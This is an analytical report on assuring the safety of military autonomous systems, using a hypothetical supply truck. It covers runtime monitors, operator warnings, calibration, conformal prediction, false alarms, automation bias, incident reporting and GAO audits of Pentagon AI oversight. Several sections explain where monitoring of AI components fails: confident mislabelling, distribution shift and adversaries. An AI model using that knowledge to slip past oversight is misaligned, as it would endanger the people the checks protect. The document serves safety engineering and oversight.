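The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for testing autonomous systems, but says that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. For the truck and the F-16, the boundary is a distance that sensors or maps can supply. Many military hazards have no such quantity to measure. When a Patriot battery misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, for example, there is no shrinking margin to warn of the error, and a monitor could detect it only by identifying the aircraft correctly.

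A second classifier that used the same radar tracks would often make the same mistake. The coded radio query that failed in 2003 was a better safeguard in principle, because it used separate information.

Designers can sometimes replace a check that has no clear boundary with one that does. The bumper scanner checks only whether something is in the way, not whether it is a person, so it sometimes stops needlessly. This approach does not work for an air-defence battery, because a rule against firing at anything would make it useless.

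A monitor can enforce the limits of place and time that Directive 3000.09 requires for a weapon. For example, it can block a shot outside a permitted area, or one into a safe corridor while friendly aircraft are returning. Within those limits, the choice of target still depends on the classifier and on whoever supervises it.

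## Telling the operator that something is unsafe

A safety monitor can take over only where it has a limit to enforce and a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. Otherwise the operator has to decide what to do, and needs a warning early enough to decide well. For the warning to help, the system must detect the dangerous condition and rank the warning above other messages it could send. The warning must then reach the operator, who has to understand it and still have the time and means to act.

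Suppose the supply truck detects 95 per cent of unsafe situations, ranks 95 per cent of those correctly, and gets 95 per cent of the resulting messages through to its supervisor. He understands 80 per cent of the messages that arrive and has time to act on half of those. The whole chain then works in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 34 per cent

of unsafe situations. A perfect detector would raise this only to 36 per cent. Sending the warnings early enough for him to act on nine out of ten would raise it to 62 per cent. A detection rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a warning gives.

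### What a useful report contains

The operator needs to know what has happened, how certain the diagnosis is, what could follow, and what he can do. "Perception degraded" conveys almost none of this. If the truck has a dirty lens, a better message would state that a self-test has confirmed dust on the front camera, that the truck may miss people more than 10 metres away, that it has slowed to 3 metres per second, and that someone should wipe the lens. The 1991 message to Patriot crews warned about very long running times but did not state how many hours they could run the system before they had to restart it.

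*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which concerns autonomous ships, lists what such a display could draw on, including the ship's operating mode, the confidence of its sensors, visibility, traffic and the quality of the communication link. It also lists signs of the operator's state, such as how slowly he responds. The review adds that showing operators more of the system's workings does not always lead them to trust it to the right degree.

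Warnings also differ in what they are based on and what the operator should do next.

| Kind of report | Example on the truck | Basis | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault alarm | The laser scanner has stopped sending data | A self-test | Stop the truck and send a mechanic |
| Low-confidence warning | A shape could be a person or a bush | The detector's own estimate | Look at the picture and decide |
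| Notice of leaving the operating conditions | Snow is falling, and the army has approved the truck only for dry tracks | A comparison with the approved conditions | Recall the truck or knowingly accept the risk |
| Report of harm | The bumper has registered an impact | An impact sensor or a witness | Send a medic and halt the other trucks |

A single amber light for all four would hide these differences. The truck can leave its operating conditions while every part is working and the detector's confidence is high, so a fault alarm can't replace the notice about snow. A report of harm comes too late for the person who was run over, but it can protect the next one, and it should go out before anyone knows the cause. The status feedback that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons would most naturally cover faults and operating modes. Doubt is harder to report because the system must first detect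 its own uncertainty.

### How a detector can signal doubt

The truck's detector gives each object a score, such as 0.9 for "person". The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the detector is right, so that nine in ten objects with a score of 0.9 are people. Engineers check this by grouping test pictures by score and counting. If only 700 of 1,000 objects with that score are people, the detector is overconfident, and the engineers can correct the scale so that those objects score 0.7. The correction doesn't make the detector any better at telling people from bushes. If one object in 20 on the track is a person, a program that scores every object at 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the people.

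Engineers can also check whether a picture resembles anything in the training data. One method takes the numbers that the network computes internally for a picture and measures how far they lie from those of the nearest training pictures. The truck raises a flag if the distance is larger than for, say, 99 per cent of ordinary pictures. Snow might well exceed that threshold. But the truck processes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, so flagging 1 per cent of them would produce 360 flags an hour on a normal track. Successive pictures look alike, so the flags would come in clusters, but the supervisor would still see far too many. A flag also shows only that the picture is unusual, and the detector may still be right about it.

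*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose the truck predicts where a walking soldier will be one second from now. The engineers record 99 soldiers, measure how far off each prediction was, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is, say, 0.6 metres, so the truck draws a circle of that radius around its next prediction. If the next soldier comes from the same conditions, his error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th error is therefore at least 90 per cent. In general, for a target of 1 − δ and K recordings, the engineers use the error at rank

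(K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.

The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely, but it doesn't require knowing how the predictor works or how its errors are distributed.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of recordings that the engineers might have collected. An army would rather have a guarantee for the set it actually has. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two. For 19 out of 20 sets of 99 recordings, the true coverage lies between about 83 and 95 per cent. More recordings narrow that range. Stricter targets also require more recordings, and the engineers need at least 999 to cover 999 cases in 1,000.

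A detector that chooses between two labels outputs a set containing one, both or neither. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats a set with one label as a confident prediction, a set with both as an ambiguous one, and an empty set as a sign that neither label fits well enough. Given these sets, the truck could drive on past "debris", but slow down and alert the supervisor if the set is "person or debris" or empty.

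### When the conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and coverage can then fall below its target. Long and colleagues point out that calibration data may be old or come from surroundings, sensing conditions or tasks that differ from those the system meets later. This would happen with the truck if the engineers recorded soldiers walking and the soldiers then ran for cover. If four in ten running soldiers end up more than 0.6 metres from the predicted spot, the circle looks the same as before but misses four in ten soldiers instead of one in ten.

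Recent experiments have found such losses. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes tests on varying mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The standard method missed its target for some mixtures, while three adapted methods met it for all of them. A worst-case method also met the target but overshot it by a wide margin, which usually means larger sets than necessary. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recovered some of the lost coverage on standard image collections, again with larger sets. For the truck, larger sets mean more shapes that might be a person, and so more stops and alerts.

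The shift can also be so large that little of the old calibration remains useful. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines models calibrated before the COVID-19 pandemic and applied after it began. On the tasks that failed worst, a measure of the gap between the old and new scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, where the maximum is 1.

The repairs that come with a guarantee need some limit on the shift. Long and colleagues, for example, derive thresholds that remain valid if the user can state beforehand how far the new conditions may differ from the old. An army might estimate this from records for weather, but an enemy trying to confuse the truck has no reason to stay within the estimate.

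### Confident mistakes

None of these methods reliably catches an error when the detector's confidence score is high. Suppose the detector labels 10,000 objects as debris, each with a score of 0.99, and 9,900 of them are debris. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the other 100 objects may be all the prone soldiers the truck encountered, each mislabelled with a score of 0.99.

The check for unfamiliar pictures may not flag a prone soldier, because a muddy uniform on the ground can look much like the sacks and logs in the training data. Conformal prediction would return the single label "debris", and its guarantee would still hold on average, because prone soldiers are rare enough to fit within the share of cases it is allowed to miss. Calibrating separately on rare cases would help, but only if someone had already identified prone soldiers as one of them.

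A warning about this kind of error has to come from information the detector does not use. For example, the bumper scanner may register an obstacle on ground the planner has classed as clear. A soldier who has just rolled out of the truck's way also knows something is wrong, so he should have a quick way to report it and stop the truck.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Even a sensitive warning system can produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose an unsafe situation arises once in 1,000 hours, the system detects 95 per cent of them, and it gives one false alarm every 10 hours. In 1,000 hours it produces on average 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

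0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.94 per cent.

With four trucks, the supervisor gets a false alarm every two and a half hours and a real one about every 263 hours. If he works 12-hour shifts, that is nearly five false alarms per shift and one real alarm about every 22 shifts.

A higher detection rate hardly changes the share, as the table shows. The lower detection rates in the third and fourth rows illustrate that a less sensitive alarm usually misses more of the danger.

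| Unsafe situations | Detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 95% | One in 10 hours | 0.9% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 100% | One in 10 hours | 1.0% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 90% | One in 100 hours | 8% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 60% | One in 1,000 hours | 38% |
| One in 10 hours | 95% | One in 10 hours | 49% |

In the fourth row, more than a third of the alarms are real, but the system misses four unsafe situations in ten. The last row shows the same alarm as the first, but used in a more dangerous place, such as a crowded unloading point. Designers can therefore alert the supervisor only where people are likely to be on the track, and let the truck slow down by itself elsewhere.

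People respond less to alarms after experiencing many false ones. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, review older experiments on this "cry wolf" effect. In a simulated drone task, operators followed alerts less quickly and less accurately when many of them were false. In another experiment, users lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it made none on difficult ones. If a supervisor ignores half of the alarms, a system that detects 95 per cent of unsafe situations protects soldiers in fewer than half of those situations.

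The evidence is mixed. In a luggage-screening experiment that Smith and colleagues also cite, people found more threats when the aid's false alarms were on objects that clearly differed from the real targets. Such mistakes are quick to dismiss and may keep people alert, but in the other experiment it was the obvious mistakes that damaged trust.

### How much should the system disclose?

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied this question with a simulated task in which a computer recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and the participant accepts the advice or picks the other. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each. The display showed little of the computer's reasoning in half of the missions, and in the other half it also showed which factors the computer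 had considered and how they affected each vehicle. About half of the students also saw whether the computer was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

The computer was right in 75 per cent of missions. With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice in 91 per cent of cases, up from about 86 per cent with the sparse one, and made correct decisions about a second faster. But they rejected wrong advice about as often with either display, in 73 and 72 per cent of cases. These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 86.5 per cent with the fuller display and 82.5 per cent with the sparse one. Students had been right in about 83 per cent of the practice missions, which they did without the computer, so advice with little explanation seems to have done almost nothing to improve their accuracy.

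The confidence labels were calibrated but brought no overall benefit. The computer was right 90 per cent of the time when it was highly confident and 60 per cent when it was somewhat confident. Students paid attention to the labels, but they caught only 64 per cent of the wrong advice given with high confidence, compared with 74 per cent of other wrong advice. The labels thus made people worse at catching confident errors, which the software cannot catch itself.

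Earlier studies of confidence displays disagree. In McGuirl and Sarter's study of wing icing, pilots were less likely to follow bad advice when they could see the system's confidence. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots who always did the opposite of it usually did well. If such advice were right 60 per cent of the time, the same habit would do more harm than good. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people who have a second task may also benefit more from graded warnings. The truck's supervisor has other work too, with four trucks to watch.

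*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting operators ask for explanations when they want them improves their decisions. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 participants, decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Participants asked for the fuller display in only 41 per cent of missions, and almost a quarter of those in the second experiment never did. They asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money.

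In these two experiments, the fixed, fuller display did not clearly improve accuracy either. It did improve accuracy when the results were pooled with the group's four earlier experiments, again because people accepted good advice more often. They were not clearly better at rejecting bad advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, the opposite of what they had predicted. In one older experiment, more disclosure made people worse at telling good advice from bad. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) still treats it as unclear whether showing more of a robot's beliefs helps people who share control of it.

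These experiments support showing operators the system's reasoning, but they give little reason to expect that operators will use it to find the system's mistakes. Most participants were novices at a desk, and experienced soldiers may do better.

### Watching and taking over

Operators can respond to a warning only if they are paying attention. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes a 1940s experiment in which the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a simulated radar display for rare signals. Their detection rate fell markedly within the first half hour, and many later experiments have repeated the result. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a 2025 commentary, cites studies in which trained lifeguards, regardless of experience, became worse within ten minutes at noticing drowning swimmers.

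Some researchers object that the decline in vigilance occurs only because laboratory tasks are artificial. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, takes the objection seriously but cites similar declines among drivers of automated cars and in military monitoring. People who supervise a truck that almost never fails have much the same job as Mackworth's participants. They also lose practice at predicting what the truck will do, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop* problem.

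Automated cues can give tired people some help. Smith and colleagues studied 36 active-duty US military personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours while searching sonar images for threats on the seabed. They searched once without cues while fresh. Then, as they grew more tired, they searched three times with software that marked possible targets. Their detection rate held steady across the sessions with cues, but they trusted the cues less and became worse at judging whether their own answers were right. Nobody searched without cues while tired, so the results do not show how much the cues helped. The decline in self-judgement matters because Navy operators rate their confidence in each detection, and commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to the location.

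Even an attentive person needs time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking back control of automated cars. In one collection of 520 cases the mean time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system that allows only the mean time gives many drivers too little.

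The supply truck needs 28 metres to stop if its supervisor reacts in 1.5 seconds, about 38 metres if the reaction takes 2.72 seconds, and about 174 metres if it takes 19.79 seconds. The supervisor may well be slower than drivers, who have a wheel in front of them and only one car to think about.

Some cars warn far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. The truck travels 4 metres in half a second, but its supervisor needs 28 metres to stop it. Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that results improve as drivers get more time than they need, then worsen when they get too much, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They recommend predicting how long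 the particular driver will need and adding a margin.

For the truck, this suggests that the brakes and the monitor should handle dangers that develop within seconds, such as a soldier stepping onto the track. Warnings to the supervisor are more useful for conditions that develop over minutes, such as approaching snow, a lens getting dirty, or a detector that reports low confidence more often than it did an hour ago.

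### Do soldiers believe the machine too readily?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from a survey in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

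In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

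Training may explain the difference, as the three researchers suggest, but other explanations are possible. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public only 52 per cent, which is close to guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores may not remove this effect completely.

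Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The comparison covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The experiment could not test the other form of automation bias, failing to act because the machine has raised no alarm. That form is more dangerous for a supervisor watching four quiet trucks. Better software may make it worse, since an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

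An assistant that sorts warnings for the operator can have a similar effect. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators of several drones mostly followed a software adviser and dealt with the alerts it selected before the others. They believed they could manage 7.5 drones on average with the adviser and 6.8 without it. These figures measure the operators' confidence, and an army that assigned more drones because of them would be relying on the adviser to select the right alerts.

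### Recording decisions

Records of what the software perceived and decided help people find out afterwards why a warning was missing or false. The Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation for tests, and the same instrumentation can keep these records during operation. Section 5.5.1 of the department's guidebook suggests logging the sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Analysts can then tell whether a failure came from a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. If the truck drives at a prone soldier, the repair depends on whether the camera failed to capture him, the detector classified him as debris, or the planner ignored a correct detection, and the log would show which of these happened.

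The Department of Defense warns that such tools add cost and complexity, can produce more data than analysts can handle, and may still not explain what an AI component did. For example, a log can show that the detector gave "debris" a score of 0.99, but not why.

Storage limits how much video the truck can keep. If its cameras produce 50 megabytes a second, an hour of video takes 180 gigabytes. The truck could keep only the last 30 seconds and save them permanently after hard braking, an impact, a stop order or a low-confidence detection. But if the truck makes a confident error that ends in a near miss, none of these may occur, and it would overwrite the evidence half a minute later. Saving random stretches of ordinary driving would catch a few such cases, and a button on the truck would let a soldier who jumped clear save the recording.

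### GUARD and the Army's search for unexpected behaviour

The US Army is paying for software to analyse AI behaviour more systematically. On 8 January 2026 it awarded a prototype project called Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD), worth up to about $6.3 million, to Advanced Technology International, which manages the work for the research organisation Battelle. According to the award notice, Army Contracting Command's *Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD)* (2026), the software will evaluate autonomous systems that use AI and will produce "risk profiles" of them. It is meant to find emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from how parts of a system interact.

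GUARD will do this with "Behavior-Event Graphs", networks that link inputs, actions and events, so that analysts can look for unwanted behaviour before, during and after field tests. For the truck, a graph might link the input "person no longer visible" to the action "release the brake" and the event "truck moves forward". An analyst could find that path before a test, watch for it during the test, and afterwards compare the result with the graph's prediction. It will be difficult to build a graph that includes behaviour nobody has yet seen.

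The notice describes a plan, so it contains no evidence that the method works. It also lists launchers and warhead components among the other prototype activity, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is for the software. If the prototype succeeds, the Army can award a production contract without competition. DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* calls the award relatively small and reports that neither the contracting command nor the company answered its questions.

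The Army already uses simpler monitoring in its new command-and-control software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that in a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. Isolating an application before diagnosing the problem makes sense when malicious software could spread. But the application's users need to be told immediately, because they could mistake a map that has stopped updating for one on which nothing is moving.

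### When no report arrives

A warning sent by radio is lost if the radio fails. If the truck transmits only when something is wrong, the supervisor cannot tell whether silence means that all is well, that the truck's computer has crashed, that a hill is blocking the signal or that an enemy is jamming it.

Engineers therefore have such systems send a regular "heartbeat", a short message that means only that the sender is still working. The supervisor's screen raises an alarm when several in a row are missing. Suppose the truck sends one per second and the link loses one message in ten at random. An alarm after three missing heartbeats would go off falsely about three times an hour for each truck, since

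3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 3.2.

An alarm set to sound after five missing heartbeats would sound falsely only about once in 31 hours, but the truck can travel 40 metres in those five seconds. In practice, heartbeats are also lost in bursts, for example when the truck is behind a hill, so false alarms would be more frequent than calculated.

The screen should also show how old its information is. A truck that went silent 14 seconds ago may now be 112 metres beyond where it sent the last picture still on display. A greyed-out symbol inside a growing circle would show the supervisor where the truck could be by now.

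If the supervisor loses the radio link to a truck, he can't stop it, so the people beside it need a warning that doesn't depend on that link. A horn and a flashing light would work without radio, although at night near the enemy they might put those people in more danger than the truck does. A small vibrating receiver on each soldier would be quieter, but it also uses radio, so a jammer that blocks the link to the truck could block the receiver too.

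Everyone also has to know beforehand what the truck will do when it loses contact. The army might decide that it finishes the current stretch at walking pace, pulls off the track at the next marked point and waits there for an hour. The supervisor then knows where to send someone, and soldiers know which places to keep clear. This works only if the truck can detect the loss itself, so it needs heartbeats from the supervisor as well. It should store its reports while out of contact and, when the link returns, send any report of harm before routine messages.

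## Incident records, audits and surveys

A truck's report of harm warns only one supervisor, but other units that use the same kind of truck need the warning too. Suppose an army runs 200 trucks in 50 units of four, and the software causes an unsafe outcome once in 40,000 encounters. If each truck has 30 encounters per day, a single unit sees an unsafe outcome about every 333 days and can easily put it down to bad luck. The army as a whole has about one a week, but only someone who receives reports from all 50 units can see the pattern.

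### From one near miss to every truck

Suppose a soldier lying on the track at dusk rolls clear of a truck just in time. The unit first has to save the event data, meaning the sensor recordings, the detector's labels, the brake commands and the software version. It then files a report that describes what happened without guessing at the cause, because a heading such as "operator error" can mislead investigators. Investigators replay the recording, find that the detector labelled the soldier as debris, and search other units' reports for similar cases.

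Investigators should issue a safety notice before they finish their work. They may know only that trucks with a particular software version sometimes fail to stop for people lying on the ground, but that is enough to justify a temporary limit, such as walking pace wherever soldiers may be lying down. The notice should name the affected versions and the dangerous conditions, and tell crews what to do until a correction arrives. Each unit should confirm that it has received the notice. Otherwise the sender cannot tell which units have slowed their trucks and which never received it.

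The developers then correct the software, and testers check the correction and anything else it may have changed. If this takes 60 days, the army can expect about nine more unsafe outcomes in the meantime. A notice after two days would prevent most of them if units follow it and the lower speed works.

### What the services count as a mishap

The US armed services sort mishaps into classes by injury and cost, and the class largely determines how thorough the investigation is. A mishap falls into a class if it meets either the injury or the cost threshold. The table gives the thresholds that the Pentagon set in October 2019, which it may have raised since.

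| Class | Injury | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
| C | Injury that costs at least a day of work | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| D | Lesser recordable injury | $25,000 to $60,000 |

These classes do not match the severity categories in MIL-STD-882E. An accident that causes $3 million of damage and hurts nobody is a Class A mishap, but under the standard it is Critical, the second-highest category. Anyone who compares a hazard analysis with later accident records has to convert between the two scales.

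The soldier who rolled clear fits none of the classes, because he was not hurt and nothing broke. The services accept reports of hazards and near misses, but these reports depend much more on people's willingness to come forward. The Air Force, for example, runs an Airman Safety Action Program for voluntary reports. If soldiers get clear in nine out of ten unsafe outcomes, the army in the example has a near miss about every week and a strike about every 67 days. An army that recorded only injuries would, on average, leave nine near misses unrecorded before its first record.

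Cost thresholds also work badly for cheap machines. If a $20,000 drone turns towards its own troops and then crashes in an empty field, the loss is too small even for Class D, although the same behaviour could have killed someone. As armed forces buy more cheap drones, a system based on cost will record a smaller share of dangerous behaviour by their machines.

The classes also do not show whether AI was involved, since they describe consequences, not causes. For human causes, investigators have a detailed common scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, with codes for problems such as fatigue. No comparable public scheme seems to exist for AI behaviour such as labelling an object wrongly with high confidence. An investigator can describe such an error in the text of a report, but an analyst then has to read all the reports to find every similar case. Fields for the software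 version, the operating mode and what the system perceived would make that search much easier.

### Confidential reports in civil aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines.

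The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its analysts can call whoever filed the report with questions before they remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

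Voluntary reports are useful for finding hazards that nobody had listed, but they cannot show how common those hazards are. If soldiers report one in ten near misses with an autonomous truck, and a campaign persuades them to report one in five, the number of reports doubles even though the truck is no more dangerous.

A military scheme for autonomous systems would have to combine near-miss reports with the machines' own records. A soldier can report that an autonomous truck nearly hit him, but only the truck's event data can show why. However, matching his report to a particular truck, time and place makes him easy to identify. He may have been lying somewhere he had orders to avoid, and the supervisor may have been looking at another truck, so both have reasons to keep quiet. Someone outside their chain of command should therefore match the reports to the data and remove the names before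 passing anything on.

The Pentagon is still building the means to share lessons learned from acquiring AI. GAO (2026) reported in April that Pentagon policy did not require programmes to collect these lessons.

### The ten projects in the October 2026 audit

Auditors can look for weaknesses in how an organisation manages risk before an accident happens. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum defined six tenets, and a 2022 implementation plan divided them into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) provides guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies carry out the work.

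GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one *use case*, a scenario in which it uses AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO conducted the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and updated its case summaries to March 2026.

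| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four reported none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

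Hazard analysis is meant to find risks, and a military AI project with no operational risks would be unusual, so the six offices that had identified risks are not necessarily the ones to worry about. The four that had found none either had harmless projects, had not yet considered operations, or had not looked hard enough. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were in early stages.

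Reports differ slightly on what officials said about requirements. In KJZZ's NPR story, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, four officials told GAO that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes reports the four as saying that no requirements matched, as in the table. Under either version, the projects could still have had safety requirements. For example, a requirement that a truck stop within 8 metres is a safety requirement even if nobody has linked it to a tenet. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not a binding instruction, although the department had signalled that its staff should implement them.

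Some written answers reported in Bot Mutiny described more concrete obstacles. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, and the Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. An investigator trying to find out why such a model mislabelled a soldier would lack the same information.

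### What ten answers can support

In the summer of 2025, officials responsible for three military AI projects could not tell auditors whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment. The ten answers are enough to show that a problem exists, whatever the other projects are like.

The answers cannot show how common the problem is. GAO took one case from each of ten organisations, so an organisation with few projects would have counted as much as one with many, and it warns against generalising from the sample. Even if GAO had drawn the ten cases at random, a result of three out of ten would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent, or about 25 to 246 of the 378 AI use cases that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. CDAO officials thought the true number of use cases was probably higher.

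The officials' answers were also not necessarily checked against the systems themselves. An official who expects continuous monitoring is describing a plan that could be dropped if the budget is cut. An auditor could check the plan by asking who will read the monitoring data, and later asking to see an alert that led someone to act. "Don't know" is probably a more reliable answer, because an official gains little by pretending not to know.

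The totals also don't show how many, if any, of the three projects with uncertain monitoring are among the six with identified risks. A project with known risks and no monitoring needs attention first, and finding it requires the answers for each project.

### Too few people to check

GAO found that only three of the ten positions authorised for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division were filled in February 2026, leaving three people for 378 use cases. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The working council through which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials from four components had problems in that period that closer collaboration could have eased. The council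 has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete. This number is a poor measure of safety, because one line may produce a handbook and another a tool that catches dangerous errors. The vacancies and missed meetings are clearer signs of trouble, because the services need people to pass warnings to one another. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

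The Pentagon's independent operational-test office has also shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its government staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Five months earlier, the department had issued a manual that gives testers a common approach to operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office now has about half as many government staff to check that programmes follow it.

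Another GAO review, from December 2025, compared the Pentagon's testing policies with those of leading companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* lists the practices GAO looked for, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital models of the product and asking users for feedback throughout. GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending.

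The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was that the Navy make continuous user input a formal part of its test plans. The Navy replied that its policy is already for programmes to work with fleet operators. The history of the Aegis display suggests that a formal requirement is worth having. GAO argued mainly that these practices would deliver weapons faster, so good testing need not conflict with speed.

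### The case for speed

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to move much faster. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, he called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His main initiative is Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to establish the new drone headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that the command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

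There are serious reasons to field counter-drone weapons quickly. An enemy with cheap drones can change tactics within weeks, so a defence that spends a year in review may arrive after the threat has changed. Unauthorised drones have also been flying over US bases, in some cases reportedly in coordinated swarms. Soldiers waiting for a counter-drone weapon are already in danger, and a safety review that covers only the weapon's own hazards leaves out the danger of not having it.

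Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 5 November instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The late September version it replaced barred repeated weapons-safety reviews unless something material had changed. Vincent's listed corrections concern legal staff and the routing of legal reviews, so this rule probably remains in force.

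Recording delay as a risk is sensible if officials also estimate what the review might prevent. Suppose a base has a 2 per cent chance each month of a drone attack that would kill five people, and a new gun would prevent half of those deaths. Each month without the gun then costs

0.02 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.05 deaths on average.

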